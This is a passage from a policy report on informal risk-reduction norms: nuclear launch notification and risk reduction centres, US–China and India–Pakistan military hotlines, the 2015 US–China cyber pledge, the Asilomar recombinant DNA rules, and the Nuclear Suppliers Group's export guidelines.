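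Planned missile tests are much easier to report than accidents, since the government knows about them beforehand and has nothing to be ashamed of. The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches that went beyond a country's own territory toward the other side. In May 1988 the superpowers extended the requirement to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The sender gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area, and the notice stays valid for four days in case of delay. Negotiators had planned to include this rule in the START treaty, but that month they separated it into its own agreement, which they signed within weeks, while START took another three years.

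| Agreement | What each side must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems or interference with them | Immediately, if there is a risk of nuclear war |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Missile launches beyond its own territory towards the other side | In advance |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Activities that endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas | 3 to 5 days ahead |
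| Launch notification, 1988 | All launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours ahead |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | At least 14 days ahead |

In 2000 the two countries agreed to a more ambitious scheme, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early warning data around the clock. Talks stalled in 2001 over missile defence, funding, legal liability and tax, and the governments eventually gave up without opening the centre. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The first START treaty fits this view poorly, since it was very intrusive and ran its full term.

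### Permanent offices in Washington and Moscow

US Senator Sam Nunn and John Warner, by then also a senator, led a group that proposed nuclear risk reduction centres in 1983. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the group wanted them to help manage crises, respond to nuclear terrorism and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. In September 1987 the governments agreed to more limited Centers, which exchange the notices that other agreements require and whose staff do not negotiate. CIA reports from the talks suggest that Moscow insisted on a strictly nuclear role.

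Each country has its own Center, in the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow. The text in the Conference on Disarmament's records puts each Center under its own government's control. The Centers have no joint director or budget, so they are not a standing agency in the usual sense, but they are permanent. Staff in Washington work around the clock, translating incoming messages and passing them to the right officials. The two Centers also test the line every two hours, so neither would long mistake a broken line for deliberate silence. Rivals can evidently get much of what an international secretariat provides without founding an international organisation.

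The American Center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Under New START the two countries exchanged over 25,000 notifications in the 12 years before Russia suspended its participation, or about six a day. Most were routine reports about weapons and their movements. The American Center also took on work for treaties on chemical and conventional weapons, and later on cyber incidents. By 2023 it served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners.

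Staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers crashed an airliner into the Pentagon, cutting the usual military link to Moscow, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The deputy secretary of state used the Center to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, found a framed copy of the message on the office wall.

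Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that let them order a nuclear strike. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the military. If Norway had sent the notice to the Russian Center, which is in the Defence Ministry, it would probably have reached the right people.

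These two cases are suggestive, but nobody knows whether Russia would have misread the American alert in 2001. Gottemoeller, a former American under secretary of state for arms control, has reason to think well of the Centers, and she and Zhukov concede that little public evidence shows the Centers have prevented an accidental war. The stronger argument is that the Norwegian failure was an ordinary clerical one, and an office dedicated to passing on such notices is a cheap way to avoid it.

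### After Ukraine and New START

Russia stopped sending New START data in early 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hammer reports that the American Center had been receiving over 1,000 messages a year from Russia, and that officials expected the total to fall below 10% of its 2019 level. Moscow kept up the least demanding parts of the arrangement, which were staffing its end and the regular line tests. Routine contact therefore survived the political crisis, but without most of the information it used to carry.

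Launch notices are the most useful part to survive. Alberque and colleagues believe that both countries still comply with the 1988 agreement, though they rely mainly on official statements and the absence of accusations. Russia even used the Centers' channel to give notice of a real attack, when it first fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. A Pentagon spokesperson said the notice came "briefly before the launch", according to Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026). The Oreshnik has an intermediate range, so the 1988 agreement did not clearly require notice. The notice made Washington less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it did not protect the people in Dnipro, where the missile landed. It is unclear whether Russia gave notice of the second strike, in January 2026.

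The Incidents at Sea Agreement also remains in force. Alberque and colleagues say the navies have held their review every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. In February 2026 the American command in Europe restored contact between senior commanders, which the two sides had suspended in 2021.

As of November 2026, Russian officials say they remain committed to launch notification and crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States has proposed a launch notification arrangement among the five recognised nuclear powers, but they have not reached a consensus. The main gap is China, which has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement but has no such agreement with the United States and remains outside the Hague Code of Conduct, under which more than 140 states promise notice of launches. In July 2026, China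 tested a submarine-launched missile in the South Pacific after giving several countries in the region only hours' notice. More than 40 states then called for at least 24 hours' notice of such tests, and China rejected the request, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Launch notification would be a sensible place to start, since the United States and China are the only pair among the three without an agreement on it.

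## US–China military hotlines and the 2015 cyber pledge

Although the United States and China have no agreement on missile launches, since 1998 they have set up a leaders' hotline, a military telephone link, regular maritime talks and several written understandings. But Chinese officials have often delayed or refused American calls during crises. In 2015 the two governments also pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking, an informal norm that China seemed to follow for a while.

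### The links since 1998

The talks that led to the first hotline began after a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Several later links also followed disputes.

| Year | Link | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Yearly meetings of senior officers, and working groups, on safety at sea and in the air |
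| 1998 | Leaders' hotline | A secure telephone line between the presidents |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Encrypted calls between senior defence officials, with video from 2015 |
| 2014 | Two memoranda | Voluntary notice of major military activities; rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet |
| 2015 | Two annexes to the memoranda | Rules for encounters between aircraft; procedures for crisis calls |
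| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | A way to raise problems with requests for help in hacking cases |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Meetings of defence officials on how to communicate in a crisis |

The 1998 maritime agreement set up meetings much like the yearly reviews under the US–Soviet agreement of 1972. The rules of behaviour came 16 years later and are not legally binding.

Calls on the Defense Telephone Link have to be arranged first. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the names of the callers, the reason for the call and a time. Ordinary calls need 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* repeats the common claim that the link always requires this notice, but the Department of Defense's 2015 annex, *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link*, lets either side request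 a call without notice in a crisis. The other side should answer in writing within 24 hours and can offer a different official if the right one is unavailable. It can also decline, since the procedure is voluntary.

Even 24 hours is slower than the Moscow–Washington line was in 1967. That line also carried text, which one government can send without the other's consent, whereas a telephone call needs both governments to agree. A Chinese minister can therefore decline a call without breaking any rule, and the American message goes undelivered.

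### Unanswered calls

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near China's Hainan Island. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Michael Green, then on President George W. Bush's national security staff, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed.

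The Defense Telephone Link did not ensure that the two militaries could reach each other in a crisis. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Pentagon called and "it just rang", a former adviser recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Neither the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top American general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks.

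China's clearest refusal to talk came in February 2023, when its defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined to speak to the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Austin had asked for the call within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal publicly and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

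The hotline equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and did not call back.

China has answered at least one important call on the Defense Telephone Link. In autumn 2020, Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump would start a military crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen, and the Chinese side seemed to welcome the reassurance.

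### Why Beijing refuses

American officials mostly see China's handling of the hotlines as a refusal to manage crises. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators after the balloon incident that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington. Green thinks the Chinese military wants American forces near its coast to be "anxious and nervous", so it has no interest in reassuring them. Pacific Forum (2022) argues that Beijing uses hotlines to assign blame and to stall until it has the most leverage.

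Some of the delay may come from how China makes decisions. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot say anything to Washington until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. An officer who talked to the Americans on his own initiative might be accused of being under foreign influence.

Chinese officials and scholars have a different complaint, that American ships and aircraft operate so close to China at all. A hotline makes those operations less dangerous for the Americans, so in Beijing's view it encourages more of them, like "seatbelts for speeders". Hu Bo, of Peking University, adds that Washington and Moscow were military equals, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot risk being as open.

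A government can also communicate by refusing a call. The Chinese ministry said the United States had "seriously violated international norms" by shooting down the balloon, which China described as a civilian weather balloon. If Wei had taken the call, he might have seemed to accept that the two militaries could simply smooth the matter over.

The seatbelt argument fits the record poorly, although it is reasonable in principle because people who feel safer may take more risks. American surveillance planes were flying near China before the Defense Telephone Link existed, as the 2001 collision shows, and the patrols continued while China was refusing calls. If China meant to discourage the patrols by refusing calls, the refusals have had little visible effect.

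Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says in an interview by Mishra (2024), in *China*, that China usually prefers private, direct talks with the other government when it is genuinely worried about escalation. Before it had direct talks with Washington in the early 1970s, it sent messages through Pakistan and Romania. Zhao thinks a major reason for its reluctance to discuss risk reduction is that China and Western countries disagree about which military behaviour is risky.

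The record fits his account fairly well. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 the Americans were calling to explain harm that had already happened, so Beijing may have seen little to gain by listening. In 2020, when the call succeeded, Beijing feared an attack. This suggests that China will probably answer when its own leaders are frightened, though one call is thin evidence, especially since unofficial contacts had already passed China's worries to the Pentagon. The pattern is somewhat reassuring about nuclear war, but much less so about a crisis in which only Washington sees the danger.

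How to fix the hotlines depends on why they fail. If the problem is a slow hierarchy, the text line that Freeman and McFarland favour could help, because a junior official could acknowledge a message without having to reply to it. Mishra's interview with Zhao mentions proposals for direct lines between regional commands, which might bypass the central party bureaucracy. Neither would help much if Chinese leaders have decided not to talk.

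### Repairs since 2023

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. But Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister declined to meet the Americans in November 2024, the first such breakdown in a year.

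Contacts grew in 2026. In July a Pentagon official called communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). Around the start of September the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. Their first meeting ended a two-year break in talks at that level. The crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

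After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. This time the delay seems to be in Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP* reports that China proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The White House left it off its list of summit results, and China has not explained whether it would create a new line or only set procedures for the existing ones, according to World Journal's *美中兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*. The militaries were still trying to finish the text in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

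China's eagerness is consistent with its past behavior. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing has often negotiated such agreements to mend relations after a quarrel, and then rarely used them in the next one. Its basic objection has not changed. The Chinese statement after the May 2026 round of maritime talks praised communication but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). The revived links have not yet been tested by anything like the balloon incident, so nobody knows whether China would answer now.

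### The India–Pakistan line

India and Pakistan used a military hotline to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025, during their worst fighting in decades. The line connects the two armies' directors general of military operations.

On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. On the morning of 10 May the Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, received a hotline message from his Pakistani counterpart asking to talk, as he recounts in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. They spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing from 5 p.m. They also arranged to talk again two days later, according to Newslaundry's *India and Pakistan announce agreement to ‘stop all firing and military action’* (2025). The next day India used the hotline to protest violations and warn that it would respond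 to any more.

Accounts differ on how much credit the hotline deserves. The Independent reports that intense US-led diplomacy came first, and that the two officers had not spoken directly since the fighting began. Shaukat gives more weight to the officers' call and describes the hotline as the only confidence-building measure between the two countries that held. Both could be right, because the governments may have needed outside pressure to decide to stop fighting and needed the officers to settle when and how.

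However, the line did not prevent the fighting. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) concludes that the lack of any means to resolve differences encouraged both sides to use more and more force, and recommends a private channel between political leaders. The two countries also do not always use the lines they have. India, for example, stayed silent after it accidentally launched a missile in 2022.

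On this line, as on the Defense Telephone Link, one side asked for a call and the other took some hours to decide whether to accept. The line was usable mainly because both countries were under attack and stood to lose by continuing to fight. The two officers also had something definite to settle, the hour at which their forces would stop. Austin had nothing comparable to offer Wei after the US shot down the balloon.

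It probably helped that the call was between soldiers, because India has long rejected outside mediation in its disputes with Pakistan and could present the truce as its answer to a Pakistani officer's request. Shaukat credits trust built at working level, which is plausible, but the effect of that trust is hard to separate from the effect of both sides' need for a truce.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

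The cyber pledge called for restraint from China, which is harder to get than agreement to a hotline, and Washington backed it with a threat. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes how the pressure built. In February 2013 the company publicly traced years of theft from businesses to a Chinese military unit. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with such crimes. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and by September news reports said his administration was considering using them against China. A week before Xi's state visit, Obama said he was preparing measures to show that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

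On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The full wording, in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), leaves both governments free to hack each other for political or military secrets. Obama said the same day that he might still impose sanctions on hackers who persisted, according to *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015).

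In the agreement, each government also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of both sides' responses, and officials could use a new hotline to raise problems with particular requests.

Most informal norms have nobody to check compliance, but security companies could see some of these intrusions on their customers' networks. FireEye studied 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests, and found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from over 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives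 and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

By these figures, nearly half of the fall had happened by July 2015, two months before the presidents agreed to the pledge, which weakens the case that the pledge caused most of it. The later part of the fall may also be overstated. Victims often discover an intrusion months after it starts, so a count made in June 2016 would probably have missed some recent ones.

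The figures also cover spying of every kind, although the pledge covers only theft for commercial advantage. Whether a theft broke the pledge depends on who received the data and why. Stolen navigation technology, for example, could help a navy, a manufacturer or both. FireEye found that 13 groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge, but in some cases it saw no data leave the networks, and it could not always tell what the hackers wanted.

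MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. It began within weeks of the 2014 charges, which fits their view well. But Xi was also reorganising the military, bringing its hackers under tighter central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. That alone could have reduced intrusions. Publicity may also have made the remaining hackers more careful and so harder to count. FireEye thought that all these pressures had contributed and that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes". Its evidence supports that view. American pressure probably helped, but the data cannot show how much the pledge added.

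The Trump administration said that any restraint did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, reported that China was still hacking American companies for trade secrets, as it had for more than a decade. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* notes that experts had previously put continued attacks on defence contractors in a "gray area" of the pledge, but that this accusation was explicit. Later that year the trade office said the theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication", according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

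The trade office had a motive to find a violation, because its report supplied the case for tariffs on Chinese goods. In July 2018 the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The trade office's finding is still quite credible, since FireEye had seen Chinese groups inside American companies well after the pledge. Hacking, though, was only the fourth complaint in the president's tariff order (Federal Register, 2018). Beijing could hope to avoid sanctions in 2015 by curbing its hackers, but by 2018 it would probably have faced tariffs even if it had kept the pledge.

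## The Asilomar conference and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The 2015 cyber pledge depended on Beijing to restrain its own hackers. Two older informal norms, both prompted by events in 1974, were easier to enforce. Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Governments set up the other norm through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree which nuclear exports to restrict. Neither is a treaty, but most of the people who had to follow the rules needed a grant or a licence from someone who could refuse it.

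### A hazard nobody could measure

Recombinant DNA consists of pieces of DNA from different organisms joined together. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA cut in the same way. A researcher could splice a toad's gene into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into a bacterium, which would copy the gene as it multiplied.

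The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the work might put tumour genes into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

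Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. The most reassuring evidence came from several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. Experts who met in 1973 saw no sign that the contamination had changed the recipients' cancer rates. But the new technique could create combinations that no one had been exposed to.

That summer, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and Berg became its chairman. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses,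 to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait or might never happen.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. The pause was also short, and it was not entirely voluntary in France, where the government's research agency applied it when reviewing grants that summer.

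Scientists had been worse at keeping a less prominent promise. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had agreed to share some potentially hazardous viruses only with outside scientists who signed a promise about precautions. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, notes that a number of them broke it.

### Matching containment to risk

The conference opened on 24 February 1975 and lasted three and a half days. About 150 people took part, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States, and 16 journalists watched. The participants had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what conditions.

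*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
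| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | Making a virulent microbe resistant to more antibiotics |
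| Too high for now | No experiment | Copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins |

The weakened bacteria were the conference's most useful idea. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on designing microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that any bacteria that escaped through a technician's mistake would probably die. Berg and colleagues thought such microbes could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Scientists who wanted to resume work could also offer this safeguard to those who were worried.

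The levels were educated guesses. Several experiments would have shown how dangerous the work was, but the scientists thought them too risky to do without protection. The statement therefore called its classifications interim, and proposed starting with strict rules and changing them as knowledge improved.

The consensus was also shakier than it looked. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how laboratories might be sued, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. The organisers then worked through the night on a provisional statement. When Berg called for a vote just before lunch the next day, only four or five people opposed it, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the new technique, objected that he had not seen the final wording. Ephraim Anderson, a British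 expert on gut infections, thought hardly anyone present knew how to handle dangerous microbes, but he voted yes because he had not had time to consider the issues.

Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, concludes that the scientists accepted rules because they feared the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. This is consistent with the effect of the lawyers' evening session. It also suggests that the government influenced the scientists' self-regulation before it had made any rules.

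### Guidelines with money behind them

An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976).

The guidelines gave each kind of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense *E. coli* culture can hold around a trillion cells, so about 10,000 might survive if someone spilled it all. Weakened bacteria could therefore add to the physical barriers but not replace them.

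The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that scientists followed the guidelines partly out of professional obligation and partly for fear of losing NIH funding. Few researchers could ignore NIH, because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies then required the scientists they funded to follow the guidelines too. NIH also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures, which would let rivals notice if those measures were inadequate.

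Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than a law. In 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for experiments with *E. coli* and left more of the enforcement to universities and other research institutions.

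This is a good record of compliance and adaptation, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the rules prevented. No epidemic came from recombinant DNA, which one would expect whether the rules worked or the danger was tiny. Fredrickson fairly argues that nobody should hold the absence of disasters against the conference, since the participants could not have known there would be none. Still, Asilomar is much better evidence that scientists will follow precautionary rules than that such rules avert catastrophes.

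### What Asilomar left out

Critics have complained ever since about who made the decision. Berg chose the final guest list himself, and nearly everyone on it was a molecular biologist, many of whom wanted to do the experiments. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter saying that decisions "must not be made without public participation". The conference never formally discussed the letter, though several of its signatories were molecular biologists. Scholars of science have long treated the meeting as what *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) calls "insular scientific self-regulation".

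The usual defense of Asilomar's narrow membership is that a small group of experts could finish in four days, while a broader one might have argued for years. Even Sheldon Krimsky, who listed many of the conference's failings, admitted that opening it up would have risked losing control of the issues. But outsiders seem to have done little harm when they were included later. In 1978 the health secretary made NIH add lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson worried that they would not understand the dangers, but later supported the change because it calmed the politics.

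The agenda was also narrow. Participants concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely set aside the ethics of redesigning living things. The organisers also ruled out biological warfare, on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it and the subject might cause alarm, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). At the end, a Soviet scientist told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme, which had recently begun.

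Four days of discussion would hardly have stopped that programme, and bringing up weapons might have prevented any agreement on safety. The omission still matters for anyone who wants to copy the model, because Asilomar was designed for people who wanted to avoid an accident and offered no way to stop a government that intended harm.

Money was a third gap. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' rules would have looked self-serving if the application had become public in time.

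The guidelines did not cover research done without federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). However, the National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories comply. A company that needed approval for a drug had good reason to follow the guidelines even though they did not formally bind it.

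Local politicians filled part of the gap. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required special safety training for laboratory workers and gave technicians a place on review boards. It later passed safety laws for biotechnology companies. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, these laws, rather than Asilomar, first set standards for the industry. Companies did not leave for places without rules, and clear requirements may even have helped them reassure anxious neighbours.

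### Edited babies and mirror life

Gene editing was a harder test of the norm of scientific self-restraint. By 2013 scientists had CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise tool that could make heritable changes to human embryos. Leading researchers called for a halt to such uses until there was agreement on whether they were safe and ethical. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV.

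Other researchers had known about the project and did not stop it, which Vermeer counts as a failure of governance. The project also broke Chinese ministry regulations, and a court sentenced He to three years in prison. The sentence came too late to protect the children, but it probably did more to deter imitators than any scientist's appeal. When some scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, many of their colleagues said it was unnecessary. Two major international reports later set out conditions for future trials without clearly recommending a moratorium.

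In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and the moratorium lasted months. By 2018 the tools were cheap and widespread, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety. A scientist who attended the 1975 conference told Central Florida Public Media that he now thinks researchers alone should not decide such matters, and that he finds it hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar happening again (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

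The recent warning about mirror life looks more like the scientists' warning of 1974. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium. Natural predators might not be able to eat it either, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they are safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so.

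They had good timing, because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, the group thought doing so was at least a decade away, and no industry depended on it. Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before large financial interests are involved. Deciding where to stop will be difficult, because individual mirror molecules might make useful drugs, but research on them could also bring mirror cells closer.

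At an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, about 300 participants discussed mirror life along with many other subjects. They published 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those attending, a far weaker endorsement than the near-unanimous vote of 1975. The appeal to funders may therefore matter more, because biologists who disagree with the warning can ignore a statement but still need funding for their laboratories.

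### A reactor supplied for peaceful purposes

On 18 May 1974, two months before Berg's committee published its letter, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it insisted that it had kept the promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The IAEA had no safeguards on the reactor, so no inspector could object.

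The test showed how a country could get a bomb's ingredients through ordinary trade. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty already required its members to insist on safeguards when they exported nuclear equipment, but India had not signed it, and neither had France, a major supplier. Suppliers also competed for sales, so a customer could avoid one supplier's strict conditions by going to another. In the mid-1970s, French and West German companies were selling or offering plants that could produce material for bombs.

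The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany began meeting privately in London in 1975. Their group grew to 15 members and published its guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. Washington and Moscow agreed easily despite being rivals in almost everything else. Neither wanted more nuclear-armed countries, and each could give up a few sales if the other did too.

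### How the suppliers' rules work

The group's main list covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors, uranium and enrichment equipment. It is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, to guard them against theft and to obtain similar promises before passing them on. Members also agree to be particularly cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

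The group held no full meeting for more than a decade after 1978. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western companies, often legally, because machine tools and similar goods also have ordinary industrial uses. In 1992 the suppliers adopted a second list for these dual-use goods. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. Before that, a country could put an imported reactor under inspection while running another in secret.

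Members also tell each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export. Others are then expected to consult the member that refused before approving essentially the same sale. Suppose, for illustration, that a smuggler approaches ten countries, and each has a 10% chance of being fooled into approving the sale. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the others always follow the first country's refusal, the chance falls to 10%. But sharing refusals spreads mistakes, since one wrong refusal can cut an innocent buyer off from all ten countries.

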